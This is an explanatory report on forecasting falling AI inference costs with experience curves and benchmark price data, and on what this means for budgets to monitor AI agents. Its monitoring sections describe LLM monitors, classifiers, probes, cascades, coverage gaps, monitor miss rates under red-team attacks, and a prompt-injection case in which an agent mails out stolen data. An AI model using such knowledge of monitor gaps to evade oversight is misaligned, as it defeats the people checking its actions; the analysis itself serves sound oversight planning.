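# Forecasting the falling cost of AI inference and what it means for monitoring budgets

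## What are inference costs and monitoring budgets?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or working code. Before anyone uses the model, a developer pays to train it by adjusting its parameters over a large body of data. Each inference request then costs money because it takes up time on specialised chips, so the total inference cost rises with the number of people and programs that use the model and with the length of the work they give it.

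A monitoring budget is what an organisation spends on checking what its AI models do. Other AI models now do much of this checking, on the same kinds of chips, so a fall in the price of inference cuts the cost of both the checking and the activity that needs checking. Forecasts of how far the price will fall are often based on the history of other technologies, particularly the experience curve, in which unit cost drops by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

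### How providers bill for inference

Providers count text in tokens. A token is a short word or part of one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates in its price list, *Pricing*, that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Each category of token has its own rate per million. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calculates a customer's charge by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

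Input tokens are what the model reads, including the user's request, a company's standing instructions and any attached documents. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost five times as much as input on both companies' current flagship models. Many models also write out their working at length before they answer. The rate table in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide from the software vendor eesel, shows that these reasoning tokens count as output, so a customer can pay for several pages of working to get a one-line answer. Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and stored. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to store text for five minutes, and at most a tenth of the normal rate each time the model reads it back.

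Caching makes the most difference for agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and then either writes text or calls a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The result is added to the conversation, which the model rereads in full at the next step.

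A short run of ten steps might open with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and a tool returns 1,500, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a step. Over the ten steps the model reads 190,000 tokens, but only 28,000 of them appear as input for the first time. The run costs 54 cents at the standard rates for GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

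| Tokens in the run | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | 28,000 | $10.00 | $0.28 |
| Earlier input, read back from the cache | 162,000 | $0.40 | $0.06 |
| Output, including reasoning | 5,000 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 195,000 | | $0.54 |

Without the cache, the same run would cost $1.72. On GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company, every rate is a quarter as high, and the run costs 14 cents with the cache. OpenAI currently charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service and takes 40 percent off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours.

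### Price, cost and capability

The price a customer pays for inference differs from the provider's cost, which few providers publish. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) partly get around this by using the prices of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, to estimate cost. Any company can sell access to such a model, so the researchers expect its price to stay close to the cost of the hardware time. A closed model's price may include a wide margin. Prices can also be below cost. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in August 2026 the company stopped charging most subscribers for the tokens that an automated safety check uses in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic still had to pay to run the check. Whether a monitoring budget should use price or cost depends on who does the monitoring. A developer monitoring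 its own models bears the cost of running the monitor, while a bank monitoring agents it rents pays something near the list price, less any volume discount.

The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a task. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models can have a lower price per token and still cost more per task, because they write so many more tokens. Conversely, a task can become cheaper while the base price per token stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it kept the base price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens but cut the charge for reading back processed text by 75 percent, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That cut saves about 16 percent on the ten-step run above. On a 100-step run it saves about half, reducing the bill from $15.79 to $7.77, because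 re-reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while new text grows only in proportion to it.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of a given level of performance at a given date. The frontier cost is the cost of doing a task with the best model available at that date. Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the fixed-capability price on standard tests fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, while the frontier cost of running those tests rose by a factor of three to 18 a year. In their example of how both can happen, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a one percent gain in performance takes 100 times as much of it, so record performance costs ten times more than before.

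List prices alone do not show either trend, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but the saving on a task still depends on token use. The difference between the two trends is large for monitoring, since a monitor that needs only a fixed level of ability gets cheaper as the fixed-capability price falls, while the cost of one that has to match the newest models follows the frontier cost.

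### What a monitor is

A monitor is an automated system that reads an AI model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags what looks harmful. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by which part of the record it reads, how often it gives a verdict, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any score at or above it. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless activity.

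The most flexible kind of monitor is a language model that reads transcripts, because its operator can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions. The safety check in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges the riskier calls before they run. It does not see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway it toward a bad decision. A quick first pass gives a one-word verdict, and the monitor reasons at length only if that pass flags the call. This is a simple cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the first pass alone flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless calls, while the full cascade flagged 0.4 percent.

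A trained classifier is a model trained to make one kind of judgement, and it is usually much smaller than the model it monitors. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half of them harmless. A classifier can miss threats it wasn't trained to detect. The ready-made classifiers that Pramod and colleagues tested, for example, had no category for prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack an AI agent.

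A probe is smaller still. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a classifier that reads those numbers instead of rereading the text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Because the watched model has already computed the activations, a probe adds almost nothing to the computing bill. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. However, only someone who runs the watched model can attach a probe, because a customer who rents a closed model sees its text but not its activations. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that they had not tested their probes against attackers trying to fool them.

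All of these monitors can work before an action or after it. Anthropic's risk assessment of its own models distinguishes "blocking interventions" from "asynchronous monitoring". A blocking monitor checks an action before it can proceed. An asynchronous monitor reads stored records later, and Anthropic by default keeps traffic from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Asynchronous monitoring causes no delay and can use the cheaper background rates, but it may not catch harm in time to prevent it. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 of a conversation and mails out the stolen data at message 68, so a flag at message 71 is too late. Across their prompt-injection cases, the median span from the agent's first harmful commitment to the harmful act was only two messages.

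Coverage is the share of AI activity that a monitor reads. It can be well below 100 percent even where a monitor is in place. For example, Claude Code's auto mode does not check file reads and edits inside the user's own project. Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

### What a monitoring budget contains

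Computing is the part of the budget that falls directly with the price of inference. It is often measured by the monitoring share, which is spending on monitoring divided by spending on the AI activity being monitored. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol monitors the ten-step run priced above. Even with the same monitor and prices, the share depends on how often the monitor reads the transcript and whether caching is used. Reading the finished 30,000-token transcript once and writing a 200-token verdict costs about 6 cents, a monitoring share of 11 percent. Writing a fresh verdict after every step costs 11 cents (21 percent) with caching and 44 cents (81 percent) without it.

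Human review can easily cost more than the computing. The cost of review depends mainly on the false positive rate, the share of harmless activity that a monitor flags. For example, an operator with 100,000 of these runs a day, each with ten harmless actions, would get 4,000 false alarms a day from a monitor that wrongly flags 0.4 percent of actions. If reviewers earn $50 an hour and spend five minutes on each alarm, the day's review costs about $16,700, compared with $11,300 for a monitor that gives a cached verdict at every step. Cheaper tokens reduce the review cost only if the operator spends the savings on a more accurate monitor or on another model that takes over some of the review.

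Operators can avoid some of this work. Anthropic returns a blocked command to the agent, which looks for a safer route, and asks a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People are not especially reliable at this kind of checking. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command during a coding session. They stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. The testers did worse as they saw more prompts.

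Engineering covers writing policies, collecting training examples, setting thresholds, and repeatedly trying to break the monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test auto mode, and after repairs the monitor's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Probes need engineering too. A live service may run many at once, and according to *GateWatch* (2026), each must then be accurate, compact, fast, and interpretable enough for engineers to debug. Much of this expense is the same for a thousand runs as for a million, so it costs small operators the most per run.

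Monitoring can also add delay, which isn't billed but is noticeable to users. A blocking monitor can make an agent wait at every step, and Anthropic exempts routine edits from auto mode partly to avoid this. The length of the delay depends on the monitor's design. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small classifier can read a prompt in parallel with the main model, and that a two-stage system adds waiting time only for the few inputs that reach its second stage.

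### Two answers

On one view, cheaper inference makes oversight affordable. Monitoring uses inference, so if the capability it needs stays roughly fixed, its cost falls as fast as the price of inference at that capability. An operator that can now afford to check only a sample of its traffic could later check all of it, perhaps with several different monitors, for a small addition to its bill.

On the other view, cheaper inference mostly increases AI use that nobody monitors. As prices fall, people run more agents, and some of the growth happens where there is no monitoring, such as open-weight models on private machines or sessions in which the user has turned the checks off. Even if an operator monitors a constant share of its traffic, the unmonitored amount grows with the total. An operator that keeps reading 90 percent of its traffic while that traffic grows tenfold ends up with as much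 unread traffic as it once had in total.

Both views could be partly right, since monitoring might take a smaller share of spending even as the amount of unread activity grows. The disagreement is about how fast the price of a given level of capability falls, how capable a monitor must be, how much human work its flags create, and how much use grows as prices drop.

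## How well have experience curves predicted the cost of other technologies?

Experience curves began in 1936, when Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of airplane at a given plant falls by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubles (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). Researchers have since fitted the same curve to products as different as beer and memory chips. Governments have used it to justify supporting young technologies until production makes them cheap.

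### Wright's law in numbers

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, Wright's law is a straight line. If y is the logarithm of unit cost and x is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

y = y₀ + ωx

where y₀ is the log cost of the first unit. The exponent ω is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. Doubling cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^ω, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^ω. An exponent of −0.32 gives Wright's 20 percent.

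Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the exponent for 51 technologies. Four of them show how widely learning rates vary:

| Technology | Exponent ω | Learning rate | Years for cumulative production to double | Average fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 44% | 1.2 | 39% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.680 | 38% | 1.1 | 36% |
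| Solar modules | −0.380 | 23% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 5% | 1.9 | 4% |

Forecasting a technology's cost from its learning rate also requires an estimate of how quickly cumulative production will double. DRAM got cheaper about three times as fast per year as solar modules did, partly because each doubling cut its cost by a larger percentage and partly because the doublings came twice as often.

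### The rival model: a constant annual fall

The main alternative to Wright's law ignores production and assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Forecasters often call it Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as a random walk with drift:

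y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year the log of cost changes by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n. The shocks are permanent, so if costs fall less than usual one year, every later forecast starts from a higher point. Fitting one straight line through all the years would treat that year as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond found that this method gives worse forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

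The two models have very different implications for policy. Under Wright's law, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. Under the time trend, it can only wait. Yet if production grows steadily, they give the same forecast. Suppose the log of cumulative production rises by r every year. Wright's law then implies that the log of cost changes by ω times r every year, which is a constant annual fall:

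μ = ωr

Sahal pointed out this identity, now called Sahal's identity, in 1979. For solar modules, r is 0.318 and ω is −0.380, so the identity predicts a μ of −0.121, which matches what Lafond and colleagues measured. The fit for wind turbines is worse (−0.025 predicted, −0.038 measured), probably because turbine production grew unevenly. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked the identity on 62 technologies and found that it held closely for most.

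The models are hard to tell apart because cumulative production smooths out most of the ups and downs in annual production that would help distinguish them. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula which implies that if a product's output grows by about 10 percent a year, the growth of its cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of its annual production. Cumulative production therefore rises fairly steadily with time.

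The two forecasts diverge when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose growth in the cumulative production of solar modules slowed from about 37 percent a year, the rate in this data, to 10 percent. The time trend would still predict that costs fall by 11 percent a year, to 30 percent of their starting level after a decade. Wright's law would predict a fall of less than 4 percent a year, to 70 percent of the starting level.

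In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at recent growth rates solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Extrapolating the time trend in costs, they forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Using Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios, they forecast $12 to $15. They regard that gap as small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and they consider it an open question which method is better.

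Anyone forecasting the price of inference faces the same choice between Wright's law and a time trend. Wright's law also requires forecasting how much AI people will run, while a time trend predicts the price from the date alone.

### Testing the forecasts on past data

A curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly. Researchers therefore use hindcasts, in which they make forecasts using only the data available at a past date and compare the forecasts with what happened next.

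Farmer and Lafond tested the time trend on 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and DNA sequencing. For every technology and every possible starting year, they averaged the previous five annual changes in log cost, projected costs forward at that average rate for up to 20 years, and recorded the error. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. Five changes is very little data, but a short window leaves more years to test against.

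They also worked out how large the errors should be if the model is right. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past annual changes, the expected squared error in log cost is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, so K² sets the scale for each technology. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which even someone who knew the true trend could not predict. Each year of them adds K² to the variance. The second term, τ²/m, comes from not knowing the true trend. Estimating the trend by averaging m noisy changes gives an error with variance K²/m. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The second term is larger than the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

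For solar modules, K is about 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on 33 annual changes has a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of 1.7 in either direction. With only five annual changes, the factor is 2.3.

In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts. Shocks tend to carry over, so a year of unusually slow progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, which widens the ten-year error for solar from 1.7 to about 2.1. They chose the strength of the carry-over to match the observed errors, so a good match on average is weak evidence for the term. The fact that a single value worked across horizons from one to 20 years is stronger evidence.

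Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, at least up to 16 years of data, as one would expect if the trends were stable. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of bias, with progress a little slower than predicted. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are harder to predict. Across the sample, K rises by about 0.76 for each unit increase in the annual log rate of improvement.

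That last result means that forecasts of inference prices are less certain. The fastest improver in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of inference at a fixed level of capability has fallen by 80 to 90 percent a year, but their estimate covers less than two years. The error bars on a forecast are wider both because the price has fallen so fast and because the record is so short.

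Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10 percent a year, with about a 5 percent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their trend implies a price of about 30 cents in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate the actual price that year at about 26 cents, in 2020 dollars.

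Lafond and colleagues tested whether production figures improve on a time trend by running hindcasts of both models on 51 of the same technologies. For Wright's law they used the production that actually followed, which no real forecaster would know, and it still did only slightly better than the time trend. The two models usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, as expected from Sahal's identity. A forecaster who also had to guess future production could easily lose the small advantage.

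Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas on their 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the time trend was nearly as accurate except at long horizons. A formula that used annual instead of cumulative production, to capture economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined Wright's law with a time trend, fitted past data well but forecast erratically, a symptom of overfitting, so they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

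Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that came out differently, finding the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend. The three hindcasting studies described here are also not independent. They draw mostly on one database, which Nagy and his collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute, and J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all three.

### Trend forecasts against expert forecasts

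The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Overall, the ranges from the trend models, some using Wright's law and some a time trend, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. But all of the methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Six technologies is also a small sample, particularly since the costs of energy technologies tend to move together, as the researchers acknowledge in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

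Expert forecasts of wind power costs went out of date within five years. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that specialists surveyed in 2020 gave forecasts for 2050 that were 50 percent lower than those from a 2015 survey, because costs had dropped so much in between. Experts have also underestimated costs. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

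Large energy-system models have done no better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) notes that most of them overestimated the cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared a newer set of scenarios with their own central forecast for the cost of solar. They found that 85 percent of the scenarios still put the cost higher, although most of this gap disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs.

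Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for projecting the costs of technologies too new to have a cost trend. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and researchers then use the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. In a check on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

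### Weaknesses in the data

The hindcasts cover only technologies known to have improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear fall, including crude oil, corn, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond applied this filter to each technology's whole history, including the years being forecast.

Nobody could have applied that filter in the late 1950s, when nuclear power and solar cells were both new. By 2013 solar modules were more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. The database is itself biased, because Nagy and his collaborators took much of it from published experience curves, and people are unlikely to publish one for a product that never got cheaper. The tests therefore show how well a trend predicts the cost of technologies that improved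 over the period as a whole. They provide much less evidence about the chance that a given technology will stop improving, although they include some technologies whose trend changed along the way.

Many of the records show prices rather than costs, and the two can diverge for years, as they can for inference. The records can also miss improvements in quality. Television sets, for example, got much better over the decades, so the fall in their price understates the progress. Tracking the price of inference at a fixed capability avoids the quality problem, but that price can still diverge from the cost.

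A single curve can also hide components whose costs change at different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the investment cost of solar and wind power into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. For wind, turbines got about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the rest did not get cheaper. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, the total falls more slowly, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A monitoring budget could level off in the same way if computing gets cheaper but human review does not.

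However, splitting up the costs adds new modelling choices. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable model setups gave materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

A forecaster who only wants to extend a trend doesn't need to know whether production drives cost. But when production is about to depart from its past trend, Wright's law will forecast costs correctly only if more production causes them to fall.

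The causation could run the other way, since cheap goods sell more. Imagine a product whose cost falls by 10 percent a year only because of advances elsewhere. If a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 2 percent (a price elasticity of 2), production grows by about 20 percent a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production then gives a neat experience curve with an exponent of −0.5, or a learning rate of 29 percent, even though making more of the product does nothing to its cost.

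The economist William Nordhaus put this into a general model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer work through. In the model, cost falls by a per year for outside reasons and by b percent for each 1 percent rise in cumulative production. Demand has a price elasticity of ε and also grows by d per year on its own. When production grows exponentially, the exponent that a researcher measures is

−(a + bd) / (aε + d)

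If a is zero, this reduces to −b, the true effect of experience. Otherwise it combines all four quantities, and the data on cost and production cannot separate them.

Research spending causes a similar confusion. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that a curve with production as its only input credits production with savings that came from research. Some direct evidence also counts against experience as the main cause. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

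Separating the causes requires a period in which production followed neither price nor a smooth trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed, largely regardless of price, so output rose sharply and then fell. Ford's production of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Even so, the hours of labour per car kept falling, tracking the cumulative number built.

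The researchers assembled three sets of wartime data. For each one they estimated how much of the fall in cost went with cumulative production and how much with the passage of time:

| Wartime data | Learning rate, allowing for a time trend | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
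| Contract prices in seven branches of procurement | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. The evidence is strongest for labour hours, where the estimates changed little under different statistical methods. It is weakest for contract prices, where the effect of experience disappeared once they let each branch have its own time trend. The results also depend on their estimates of how much of each product the country had made before the war. Under other plausible estimates, the share attributed to outside progress could be as high as about 70 percent.

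Even where cumulative production does have a real effect, the cause may not be workers and managers learning on the job. In a study that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer discuss, Thompson attributes most of the gain in building Liberty cargo ships, long a standard example of such learning, to extra capital equipment. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with the Ford armoured car. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find the B-17 pattern in their wider data, but found that the effect of experience varied greatly from product to product.

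Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design. AI companies replace their models every few months, so the wartime proportions may not apply to inference. If they applied even roughly, slower growth in AI use would slow the fall in inference prices without stopping it, and a surge in use would speed it up.

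## How fast has the price of AI inference fallen?

Published estimates of how fast inference prices fall range from less than a factor of two per year to a factor of 900. A factor of two means the price halves in a year. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measured different things. Some tracked the price of a token, and others the cost of a finished task. Some looked only at the cheapest model that could reach a given test score, while others averaged across all models on sale.

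### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

The figure of 900 comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers took the score that a leading model had achieved on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. They then picked out each model that matched or beat that score at a lower price than any earlier model that had done so. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time and calculated the annual rate of decline from its slope.

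One of their series starts from GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The prices are averages that give input tokens three times the weight of output tokens.

| Cheapest model at or above GPT-4's score | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
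| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. The first and last points imply a 27-fold decline per year, but Epoch AI reports 40-fold because its fitted line starts above the actual price of GPT-4 and ends below the actual price of Phi 4. The decline was also very uneven. The price fell 46-fold between late February and early May 2024, then 8 percent over the next seven months. Phi 4 was a much better model than Gemini 1.5 Flash at nearly the same price, but a buyer who only needed GPT-4's score gained almost nothing from it.

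Across six benchmarks and many starting scores, the price of matching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The highest rate, about 900, extrapolates a shorter trend to a full year. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 63 in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12. The slowest decline was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the coding test HumanEval, where the price fell by a factor of 27 over 18 months. The fastest trends all began after January 2024, and when the researchers dropped the earlier data, the median rose from 50 to 200. They were unsure whether such rates would persist.

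The earlier rule of thumb was that prices fell tenfold each year. It came from Appenzeller (2024) at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Welcome to LLMflation* used much the same method on one benchmark, MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42 percent on it, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model could do so for 6 cents. The price of scoring 83 percent fell by a factor of about 62 in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, a slightly faster annual rate. Tenfold a year was a fair summary of that history, but it described the price per token just as reasoning models were starting to use many more tokens per answer.

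### The cost of running a whole test

To allow for those extra tokens, Gundlach and colleagues measured what it costs to run an entire benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price at which any provider sold them, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this regression:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The logit stretches the scale near the top, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for about as much as going from 50 to 68 percent. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

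A regression makes it possible to compare models with different scores, so many more models can contribute to the estimate. The main version leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both cost and score, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8× | 2.1 to 6.8 |
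| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0× | 3.7 to 13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6× | 0.4 to 6.9 |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose. The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a cost increase of nearly half each year to a 32-fold decrease, so it is compatible with no progress. The fall is clear for science and mathematics, but the intervals are still wide. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score might have halved anywhere from every three and a half months to every ten months.

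These rates are much lower than Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that they counted tokens, studied a later period and included more models. Counting tokens may matter less than one would expect. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of running the test and found similar declines. The largest difference was between a decline of 200 times a year and one of 400 times a year. However, Epoch AI's price data excluded reasoning models, for which price per token and the cost of running the test diverge most.

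The single rate for each benchmark also hides a large difference between strong and weak models. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest in each group, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This may be partly because the groups start at different prices. The first model to reach a new score is usually an expensive flagship, and smaller models soon match it. Older levels of ability are already available from cheap models, so their prices have less room to fall. A monitor that needs only modest ability would therefore start from a low price, but that price is unlikely to fall 31-fold a year.

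The cost of monitoring may also fall faster than average because monitors read a great deal and write very little. In an earlier version of their analysis, with prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. The estimates in that version also depended heavily on the choice of models. Prices fell by a factor of about 12 a year on average when only the cheapest open-weight models in each band of ability were counted, but by a factor of three to four in a regression on all the open-weight models of middling ability.

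### The cost of using the best model

In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the frontier cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period. The cost of a given score can fall while the frontier cost rises because new models keep setting the record. In the following invented example, the cost of any given score falls tenfold each year, while each new record costs five times as much as the previous one did when it was set.

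| Cost per question | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | $0.10 (record) | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| Score of 75% | not possible | $0.50 (record) | $0.05 |
| Score of 85% | not possible | not possible | $2.50 (record) |

After two years, a customer who still needs only 60 percent pays a hundredth of the original price, while one who always buys the best model pays 25 times the original price.

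Attempts to set benchmark records can be very expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Some of the measured progress in AI has therefore come from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores improved by 1.30 logits a year overall but by only 0.68 at constant cost. A model that starts at 50 percent would reach 79 percent after a year at the first rate and 66 percent at the second. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software.

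The estimate of rising frontier cost is based on the few models in the data that held a record, seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. But longer histories also suggest that frontier cost is rising. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that over seven years, the number of parameters in leading models grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Ord worries that people extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI agents can do without asking what it costs to do them. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts much of this but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any particular level of ability soon falls. Epoch AI is describing the rows of the table above, while Ord is describing the diagonal, which is the trend that applies to a monitor that has to match each new model.

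### Cost per correct answer

A cheap model that often fails can cost more per correct answer than an expensive model that rarely does. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Cost-of-Pass* by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If a model costs 1 cent per attempt and is right one time in ten, a correct answer costs 10 cents on average. If a model costs 5 cents per attempt and is right nine times in ten, a correct answer costs less than 6 cents. This calculation assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer, so it suits mathematics better than monitoring, where a missed attack may go unnoticed.

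For each problem, Erol and colleagues counted the cost of the cheapest option available, which could be a human expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024 contest. These rates are equivalent to about a 24-fold and a threefold fall per year. The fall on AIME was slower partly because any problem that no model could solve still cost the expert's fee. An average AIME problem cost $14.01 with GPT-4o as the only model and an expert as the fallback, and $2.03 with o3-mini in place of GPT-4o.

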